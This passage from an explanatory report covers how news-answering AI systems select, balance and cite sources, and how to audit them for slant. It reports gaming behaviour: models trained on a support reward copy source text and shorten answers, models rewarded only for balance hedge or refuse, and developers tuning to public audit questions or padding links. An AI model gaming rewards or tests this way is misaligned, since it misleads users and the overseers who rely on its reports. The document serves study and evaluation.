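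The list of trusted sites was itself slanted. It omitted RÚV, and its "reputable news outlets" included the Irish branch of the European Movement, which supports European integration. One reviewer flagged an article on another site as not neutral because the European Movement had published it. With a curated list, people rather than software choose the sources, and they can at least publish the list and defend it.

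### Choosing which articles reach the model

A search usually returns more articles than the model will receive. The usual way to avoid near-identical ones is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks articles one at a time. At each step it takes the article with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to any article already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) reports that popular RAG toolkits often include MMR, and that selecting for diversity improves answers consistently but modestly.

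MMR compares content, and two articles can differ in content while taking the same side. A developer who has labelled the articles could reward new origins and new viewpoints directly:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 if the origin is new + 0.25 if the viewpoint is new

Suppose the five reprints in the rent example have relevance scores from 0.95 down to 0.91. The landlords' site has 0.90, the right-rated outlet 0.85, the two left-rated outlets 0.80 and 0.75, and the statistics page 0.60. The viewpoints are "rents will rise", "little or no rise" and "past figures only". Ranking by relevance alone would fill five places with five copies of one story. The formula picks these instead:

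| Pick | Article | Relevance | New origin | New viewpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First reprint | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | 0.975 |
| 2 | First left-rated outlet | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | Statistics page | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| 4 | Landlords' site | 0.90 | Yes | No | 0.70 |
| 5 | Right-rated outlet | 0.85 | Yes | No | 0.675 |

The model now receives five origins instead of one, but the landlords' site is included in place of the second left-rated outlet (0.625). Three of the four forecasts predict a rise, although the full set of origins splits three to two. Subtracting 0.1 for a financial stake in the question would lower the site's score to 0.60, and the left-rated outlet would replace it. The forecasts would then split two to two, and the answer would no longer include the 12% figure. The weights are arbitrary, and small changes to them affect which forecasts the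 resident sees.

Another option is a fixed quota. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the model two articles that support a proposal, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results by stance. If there are too few articles with a given stance, the system looks for more down to rank 50.

They tested the quota on 210 contested questions after adding one-sided documents, written by a language model, to the collection being searched. Human reviewers checked a sample of these documents and found the claims verifiable and supported by sources. The researchers scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed the proposal. The table gives average scores when the added documents made up about 19% of the arguments for and against on each topic.

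| Method | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota. MMR let in slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, but its answers tilted further when those documents opposed the proposal, because MMR doesn't ensure that articles from the other side are included. When the added documents supported the proposal, the difference between MMR and the quota was too small to rule out chance.

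Classifying 20 documents took little time, about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer on a graphics processor and 16% on an ordinary processor. With no documents added, a language model judge rated the answers' coverage of arguments higher with the quota and instruction than without them (4.5 against 4.0 out of 5), and rated their support in the sources about the same. But the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents for about a quarter of the questions. An average near zero can also result from one-sided answers that cancel out.

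A system that uses a quota also needs to detect copies. In the rent example, the two highest-ranked articles predicting a rise are reprints of the same agency story, so the economist would fill both places. If the system first removes the copies, the second place goes to the landlords' site, and the right-rated outlet drops out.

### Measuring disagreement before the model writes

Some systems estimate how much the retrieved articles conflict and choose the kind of answer accordingly. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to read each passage and divide a total of 1 between the competing claims and "uncertain". Suppose the model assigns 0.8 to a rise in rents for one article and 0.8 to little change for another, leaving 0.2 uncertain in each. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At its most cautious setting, the method adds all of this to the uncertainty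 that the articles share (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 0.68, which leaves 0.16 for each claim. Depending on the total uncertainty, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

On a set of ambiguous questions, the method hallucinated an estimated 34.8% of answers, compared with 45.3% for an earlier corrective method. It handled conflicts correctly in 51.2% of cases, up from 35.2%.

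The method treats every passage as separate evidence. If two reprints of the same article each give a rise a probability of 0.8, the combined uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.04, although the second reprint adds no evidence. The method deliberately merges different wordings of a claim so that they strengthen it. A news-answering system would have to group articles by origin first, or five reprints of one economist's guess would raise its probability almost to 1.

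### Instructions

Instructions are the easiest measure to apply, since they need no training and a company can change them in a day, but their effect is limited. Anthropic calls the even-handedness rules in Claude's system prompt "not a foolproof method". In the Icelandic experiment, the list of trusted sites raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to only 21%. The instruction in the quota experiment did little on its own because it could not supply the missing articles.

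*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested four prompts meant to reduce bias in 13 models as they summarised sets of left, centre and right articles about the same event. One prompt gave the model the role of a fair summariser, and another listed the publishers' political leanings. Whether a prompt helped depended heavily on the model. The summaries' tone towards the people and organisations in the news often differed from the sources' tone, and none of the remedies tested fixed this, including having a large model pick the fairest of several summaries.

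Huang and colleagues scored balance both by how equally a summary represents the left, centre and right and by how closely it follows the mix in its sources. If six of ten articles come from the left, two from the centre and two from the right, no summary can score perfectly on both measures. A prompt that asks only for "fairness" doesn't specify which measure to prioritise.

Prompts can also encourage too much caution. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a "balanced" prompt with instructions to consider all perspectives and "be cautious and hedge accordingly." Hedging suits a disputed forecast, but a model that hedges everything may also write that the rent law "appears to" cap yearly increases, even when the text of the law makes this clear.

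### Training on character and symmetry

Training can build a preference into a model so that the preference no longer depends on an instruction. Anthropic describes a method called character training, in which it writes traits in the first person and then uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which score higher the closer they are to the traits, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. One trait, used with similar ones since early 2024, is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or only conservative positions.

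Anthropic calls the process experimental. It published no comparison of the same model with and without these traits, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute to Claude's high scores for even-handedness. Because the published traits concern opinions, tone and persuasion, they would discourage Claude from praising the rent law but not from counting the agency story five times.

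In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a before-and-after comparison. For each topic in one part of their training, they generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge model then rates each new answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between the two, and an answer at the midpoint gets the highest reward.

A model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge, refuse or present both sides without answering, while one rewarded only for helpfulness adopts the slant of the request. Phan and colleagues therefore multiply the balance score by a helpfulness score, so that an unhelpful answer gets no reward however balanced it is. They also include other prompts for which they reward only helpfulness. Training on about 500 prompts of each kind raised Qwen3-14B's score for consistent framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness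 score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

These scores exceed those of every larger commercial model tested, including GPT-5.5 (38.0% and 76.3%). The comparison favours the trained model, because the judges used the same list of manipulation techniques in training and testing. The prompts also included no news articles, so the result does not show how the model would treat sources.

Balanced answers seem to be only slightly less popular than answers written for one side. In a large American survey, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that their approval was less than 10% lower.

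### Training on several sources

Other researchers train models on the documents themselves. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs with one marked as better. For Llama 3.1, the method lowered a measure of unfairness across a whole set of summaries from 1.17 to 0.39, while an instruction lowered it only to 0.83. Unfairness within single summaries fell less, from 5.09 to 4.39. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to keep a summary neutral when the user's request is slanted. Using a larger model does not solve that problem, since models with 8 and 70 billion parameters lost similar amounts of quality when the prompt was biased.

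*ReCon* (2026) deals with sources that contradict each other and sources that contradict the model's memory, two kinds of conflict that often occur together. A question about an amended rent law could involve both. Mixing examples of both kinds in training did not work well enough, so the method adds more examples of whichever kind is contributing less to learning. Its rewards depend on software checking responses against a known answer, which is possible for a question about what the law says but not for a forecast of next year's rents.

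### Rewarding supported sentences

For faithfulness, the obvious reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. Pham and colleagues, who found that copying raises this score, express the effect as a formula. Let *s*_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, *s*_a the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied. Then

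reward = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

On one set of questions, the checker accepted about 96% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B copied and 85% of those it wrote itself. Increasing the proportion of copied sentences from 30% to 80% would therefore raise the reward from 0.88 to 0.94.

Training had the effect the formula predicts. The usual remedies were penalties for copying and for drifting too far from the original model, but each replaced one problem with another.

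| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 72.8% | 14 | 0% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |

The standard algorithm, GRPO, causes part of the problem. It samples several answers to a question and makes the words of the above-average ones more likely. Every sentence in an answer gets the same credit, so a copied or empty sentence is reinforced when it appears in an above-average answer. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it affected and 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models had written themselves.

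Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately:

1. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the sources.
2. It earns nothing if it is empty, meaning that the checker accepts it from the question alone.
3. Otherwise it earns credit according to *p*, the checker's probability that the sources support it. The credit is 0 up to *p* = 0.5 and then 1 − ln *p*/ln 0.5, which gives about 0.58 at *p* = 0.75 and 1 at *p* = 1.
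4. The algorithm compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in all eight sampled answers, and divides by the standard deviation.

If one sentence in four earned full credit and the others earned none, the credited sentence would get a push of +1.73 and each of the others would get −0.58. A sentence that earns no credit can never get a positive push, whatever the rest of its answer contains.

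The researchers trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46%. In all 20 cases, the models copied less and refused less often than before training. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

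The trained models sometimes answer questions that the sources don't cover, when declining would be better. The copying rule also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own work. In news answers, an exact quotation from an economist would receive no reward under this rule, even if the answer attributed it correctly. A developer could exempt attributed quotations, but the model might then put everything in quotation marks.

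### Where the aims collide

*Faithfulness and balance.* The one-sided documents in Yang and colleagues' experiment contained supported claims, so a model could repeat them faithfully and still slant its answer. Rewarding the model for supported claims would not discourage this, and might even teach it to leave out disagreement between sources. Pham and colleagues' checker scores a claim against each piece of the sources separately and keeps the best score, so "Forecasts differ" would probably earn no credit.

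*Removing copies and keeping confirmation.* If one of the five local papers phoned the economist and checked the 5% figure before printing the agency story, its text would barely change, so a system that keeps one report per chain of copies would discard a real check. Dropping related articles can also make a fact harder for the model to find. Ross and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B documents in different genres about the same invented event. On 252 questions where no document stated the answer explicitly, the model answered 41.7% correctly from one document and 64.7% from five. Articles that share an origin may therefore help a model understand a claim. The system could pass on one full article per origin, along with any passages that appear only in the others, but none of these studies tested that.

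A fixed quota would search as far down the results as rank 50 for two articles denying that human activity warms the climate. A reward for the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer would favour a vague reply to the same question. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only contested questions, but their system has no step for recognising settled ones. A developer would have to add that step, and if it mistook a settled question for a contested one, either method would produce false balance.

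### Which combinations researchers have tested

| Measures tested together | Tested by | Left out of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A viewpoint quota and an instruction to weigh both sides | Yang and colleagues | Shared origins, quality of sources |
| Rewards for symmetry and for helpfulness | Phan and colleagues | Retrieved articles |
| Checks for support, copying and empty sentences | Pham and colleagues | Mix of viewpoints |
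| A conflict score and a choice between kinds of answer | Hossain and colleagues | Shared origins |

Metales and colleagues combined two ways of detecting copies but did not balance viewpoints. Schuster and colleagues, working with tables of invented facts, combined training against repetition with an instruction about credibility. The Icelandic researchers suggest letting web search fall back on their curated articles. This might combine the coverage of web search with the reliability of the articles, but they have not tested it.

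None of these studies grouped articles by origin and then applied a viewpoint quota, although the rent example suggests that each step changes what the other selects. The studies also didn't train a model on support and balance together. This second combination is riskier, because a model could earn both rewards by writing one well-supported sentence for each side, even when the evidence strongly favours one of them. Testing for this would require questions where the evidence is known to be lopsided, some favouring the left and some the right.

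## How to design an audit that can be trusted

Finding out whether any of these measures works in a finished product requires an audit, a systematic test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. Audits can contradict each other. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, tested four chatbots before the American midterms and found factual errors in nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections, the worst result of the four. Werdmuller's *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that Grok did best in a test of 75 questions about the May 2026 Scottish election, with errors in 8.97% of its answers.

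Both results could be right, since the questions differed and the definitions of an error may have differed too. The Scottish figure is also hard to check. It can't be a share of 75 answers, because six errors would be 8% and seven would be 9.3%. An auditor can prevent most of this confusion by making a series of decisions in order, and by making the most important ones before asking the chatbots anything.

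### Fix the standard and the baseline first

The auditor starts by writing down what counts as a failure, which figure will be the main result, and which baseline to compare it with. The invented 60/30/10 mix of citations leaned left against three baselines and right against a fourth, so an auditor who picks the baseline after seeing the results can choose which way the system appears to lean.

An audit should also report each kind of fault separately, so that people don't misunderstand its headline figure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, meaning that they contained a factual error, a clear partisan lean, a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet, or some combination of these. Many people who read "90% flawed" will think of false statements. But The Star gives the rate of factual errors in election answers as just under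 36%, so more than half of all the answers must have failed only on lean or sourcing.

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a difference by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability that at least one is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Naming the main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number reduces this risk.

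### Choose the questions

An audit that estimates how often users encounter a fault needs questions that users really ask, and collecting these takes work. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) started with the 24,069 AI Search Arena conversations and extracted 11,185 individual English questions. They kept the 1,325 about politics or health, then dropped those that did not concern the United States, which left 257 on politics and 175 on health.

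Real news questions also go out of date. People asked these in the spring of 2025, and one was whether children should get a second measles vaccine early because of an outbreak. The right answer may be different a year later.

Questions that the auditor writes are better than real users' questions for finding causes, because the auditor can reverse their political side or add a false premise. But they are poor evidence of how often errors occur in real use. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes testing false claims with innocent questions, leading questions that assume the claim, and requests from a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. NewsGuard defends the last two by saying that such users exist, but the three types of question are probably not equally common. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of answers to innocent questions, 15% to leading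 ones and 60% to malign ones. The plain average is 27%. If 90% of real questions are innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, users get false claims in about 6.5% of answers. An auditor can use both real and written questions, but should report the results separately.

### Test the product that people use

Auditors can question the consumer website or app, or the developers' API. The API is cheaper to use and lets the auditor keep the model version fixed, but the two can give very different answers.

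*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs, sending each API request a fraction of a second after the website's answer. For each question, the study compared the web domains cited in the two answers. On average, 12.0% of the domains cited in either answer appeared in both for ChatGPT, and 14.8% did for Gemini. Two runs on the same website would also differ, so using the API may not explain the whole gap, and the results may not carry over to news. Still, an auditor who measures citation balance through the API may describe a mix of outlets that few users see.

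Search accounts for only part of the difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on nine standard tests without web search. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Neither giving the API any leaked chatbot system prompts nor changing other settings reliably closed the gap.

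Outside auditors often cannot automate their questions to a consumer product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests typing the questions by hand or building a copy of the chatbot from its system prompt and a public model. A copy is a poor substitute for a system that answers news questions, because it lacks the original's search engine and content licences.

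An audit has to test the consumer product to support a claim about what users see. Experiments such as swapping outlets' names have to be run through an API, because testers can't insert altered articles into the public product's search results.

### Repeat the runs and vary one condition at a time

A single answer shows that a system can give that answer, but not how often it does. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions about Russian disinformation, three chatbots changed whether they supported the false claim in 3 to 4% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 17%. The shopping audit ran each question three times on each service, and for 27 to 40% of the questions, the system called a product "the best" in some runs but not in others.

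Repeated runs of a question have to be kept separate. Wang and colleagues ran every question five times, each time in a new chat with memory switched off, and rotated the runs among several accounts. Earlier questions in a chat can affect later answers, and if all five runs come from one account, the company may be testing a different version on it.

Location, language and wording can each change which sources a system uses, so the auditor should vary them separately. Damião and colleagues asked chatbots about the European elections only in each country's own language, so a difference between the German and Polish answers could come from either the language or the country. Asking in both languages from both countries would separate the two effects. To test the effect of wording, the auditor can use neutral and slanted versions of each question, as OpenAI did.

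### Save what the system showed

News sites rewrite their articles, so unless the auditor saves each cited page when the chatbot answers, nobody can later tell whether the chatbot misquoted the page or the publisher changed it. The record should include the answer, a screenshot, every cited page, the time, the location, the type of account and, if the product displays it, the model's name. ChatGPT doesn't show the model's name to logged-out users.

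Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also saved the network traffic behind each answer, which held details that the page didn't show. They recorded an answer that showed no sources as zero, and one whose sources they couldn't read as missing. Counting both as zero would make a system look worse sourced than it is. Answers that never appear need the same care. Only 134 of their 351 Google searches produced an AI Overview that they could analyse, so any percentage for AI Overviews describes only those 134.

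### Score the answers blind

Graders should not know which company's system wrote an answer, because people who expect Grok to lean right will find signs of it. The auditor has to remove product names and distinctive formatting, and also the names of news outlets when the test concerns wording.

Auditors usually report how often two graders agree, and a correction for chance can change the impression a lot. Cohen's kappa does this:

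κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Anthropic's test of paired prompts, two model graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but chance alone could have produced 82% agreement. Correcting for chance would give a κ of about 0.56, or (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is only moderate agreement.

High agreement between raters (κ) on one task is weak evidence that they will agree on another. In the AI Search Arena data, people and GPT-4.1 reached a κ of 0.81 when they sorted questions by purpose, such as looking up a fact or asking for a recommendation, but judging political slant is much harder.

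Because graders can also agree by sharing a bias, an auditor who uses a model as the grader has to check it against people of different politics:

1. Collect a few hundred answers, including some with slants planted in each direction.
2. Have people from the left, centre and right label each answer separately.
3. Compare the model's labels with each group's. If it matches Democrats 90% of the time and Republicans 70%, it has adopted one party's idea of slant.
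4. For each direction, measure the catch rate (the share of slanted answers that the model flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of other answers that it flags).
5. Correct the results with those rates.

Suppose 10% of answers slant left and 10% slant right. A grader that catches 80% of the first kind and 50% of the second, with no false alarms, will report 8% and 5%. The apparent tilt comes entirely from the grader. Dividing each figure by its catch rate restores 10% for both. When there are false alarms, the correction is:

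true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a grader flags 20% of answers, and it catches 80% of faulty answers but also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, the estimated share of faulty answers is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%.

No correction can settle cases where political groups disagree about an answer's slant. The auditor can report the result separately for each group's labels. The auditor can also produce a single figure by counting an answer as slanted only when most people in every group see the same slant, but this misses slants that only one side notices.

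### Report the uncertainty

The NewsGuard audit of election answers, which Novaknown reported, found partisan sites in 48.2% of 168 answers. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* answers is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives ±7.6 percentage points here. This formula assumes that the answers are independent of one another, and the design makes that unlikely. Each of the seven chatbots gave 24 answers, probably to the same 24 questions. If only a partisan site has covered some race, several chatbots are likely to cite it.

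To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers to each question and ρ is the correlation between them. The audit's ρ is not public, so the 0.5 in this table is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 answers are independent | 1 | 168 | ±7.6 |
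| Seven answers to each of 24 questions, ρ = 0.5 | 4 | 42 | ±15 |
| Fourteen answers about each of 12 sites, ρ = 0.5 | 7.5 | 22 | ±21 |

The last row applies if the analysts wrote two questions for each site and all 14 answers about a site tend to have the same result. Under the middle assumption, the true rate for questions like these could be from 33% to 63%.

More repeats would hardly reduce the margin of error. With 24 questions and a correlation of 0.5, it stays above ±14 points however many chatbots or runs the auditor adds. More questions would help, but reducing the margin to ±5 points would take about 220 questions.

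The same correlation makes comparisons between chatbots more precise. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of 24 answers and Gemini in 10, a gap of 29 points. If their answers were independent, the margin on that gap would be ±27 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to ±19, because difficult questions raise both chatbots' rates and this shared effect partly cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

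The reliability of an audit's results depends more on the number of questions or claims tested than on the number of answers collected. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and reported that they repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. If each claim has equal weight, a single claim that every chatbot always repeats adds ten percentage points to that rate.

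Researchers often estimate margins of error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. They have to redraw whole questions, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did. Damião and colleagues redrew individual mentions of parties and politicians. One page of results can contain several related mentions, so the margins of error in that study are probably too narrow.

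### Audit again, and keep some questions secret

An audit needs more than one round of tests because a product can change its sources quickly. The Ballot Brief is a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the midterms. In Washington Post tests quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Claude at first used voter guides run by nonprofits, but by the second round it was often linking to the Ballot Brief. An audit that ended after the first round would have given Claude a good rating that was soon out of date.

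Recording the model's name does not solve this, because companies make many updates without announcing them, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. The auditor can narrow down the cause by repeating the earlier comparison of live search with saved articles in each round. If the answers based on the saved articles change, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions. If only the live answers change, the cause is more likely the search or the web. Running an ordinary search engine on the same day helps to tell those two apart, since a new site that rises in both the live answers and the search engine's results has probably become more prominent everywhere.

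Auditors can also use change over time to excuse a bad audit. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, found a far lower rate of disinformation than NewsGuard had reported weeks before. NewsGuard argues that later replications naturally differ, because reliable debunks appear and companies adjust their models. That is true, but it means nobody can check the original result without the questions and saved answers. NewsGuard says it has given researchers newer prompts on request.

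If an auditor publishes every question, developers can train on them. Anthropic published its even-handedness test on the software site GitHub, so anyone can rerun it, but any developer, including Anthropic, can also tune a model to it. An auditor can instead publish half the questions and keep the other half secret. If a system scores 98% on the public half and 88% on an equally difficult secret half, about ten points of the public score probably come from familiarity with the test. After each round, the auditor publishes the secret half and writes a new one. To prove that nobody changed the secret questions after seeing the answers, the auditor can publish a hash of the file before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a character.

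Even if auditors keep their questions secret, a developer can tune its system to a measure it knows about. For example, if auditors count only links, the developer can add two right-leaning links to the end of every answer without using anything from them. Auditors would catch this by checking whether the text draws on the linked articles.

### Who should run the audit

| Auditor | Access | Interests |
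|---|---|---|
| Developers | Real questions, retrieved pages, unreleased models | Good scores help to sell the product |
| Broadcasters and newspapers | The public product, their own archives, reporters who know the stories | They compete with the assistants, and some want payment or are suing |
| Rating firms | The public product, their own databases of outlets | They sell a remedy for the faults they find |
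| Academics | The public product, APIs, and some company data where the law provides it | Striking results are easier to publish, and some depend on companies for money or access |
| Governments | Legal power to demand documents and tests | Much political news is about them |

Nobody on this list has both full access and no stake in the result. Only developers can see how often a fault occurs in real use, and they have the most to lose from reporting it. Splitting the work helps. In the test of foreign propaganda, NewsGuard supplied the false claims and NPR scored the answers, so neither controlled the whole result. A developer could supply a random sample of real questions, with personal details removed, for a university to run and score.

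Openness matters more than finding an auditor with no conflicts of interest. If a rating firm publishes its questions, answers and scores, critics can rescore the answers. NewsGuard's policy for its regular audits is to publish only the combined result for all chatbots, because it says naming the worst would distract from flaws the whole industry shares. But readers can't use a combined result to choose a chatbot, and companies can't dispute their individual scores if those aren't published.

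### What European law lets auditors see

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

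OpenAI will then have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections and public debate, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and the fee must not depend on the result, but OpenAI still chooses the auditor. The audit covers the company's legal duties under the DSA, which sets no standard for citation balance or even treatment, so ChatGPT could pass and still weigh outlets unfairly.

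The rule on data access may prove more useful for the questions about sources. Approved researchers can request company data to study such risks. The most valuable data would be the search queries and retrieved pages behind a sample of answers, because these would show whether an outlet was missing from the search results or appeared there but went unused. It is not yet clear whether researchers will get this data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions only over the coming months.

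The EU's AI Act gives officials, not researchers, the power to investigate general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from the companies that make them and, in some circumstances, test a model through an API or with access to the source code. But the Act's rules for these companies concern the model, while much of the slant in a news answer can come from the search results the model is given. Officials who tested only the model might miss that a product cites only one side of the press.

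### When a government sets the test

A state can compel access that nobody else gets, but it also has the strongest motive to call unfriendly answers biased. The American memorandum M-26-04 requires neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy, and officials could apply that requirement evenly or use it only against answers they dislike. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the text reads more like the government's terms for any high-risk contract, and that "woke" appears only in the name of the executive order behind it. Yet David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion.

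Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes. Apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the shift of power in Washington. Brookings warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative to please officials would undermine trust in the chatbots. Quizzes measure the opinions a model states, so they could miss a company quietly changing which outlets its chatbot cites.

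A left-wing government would face the same temptation. It could skew the audit without falsifying any scores, by testing only the topics on which its opponents are most often wrong or investigating only the companies whose answers annoy it. Publishing the questions and scoring rules before each round would make it harder to choose topics this way, and a fixed schedule that covers every large company would prevent the government from singling out companies.

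Outsiders can also run a swap test on the government's grader. They write answers about invented politicians, so that real facts don't affect the grade, and submit each answer twice, swapping the governing party and the opposition the second time. If the grader fails an answer that criticises the government but passes the same answer about the opposition, the government's test is partisan, even if its written rules are neutral.
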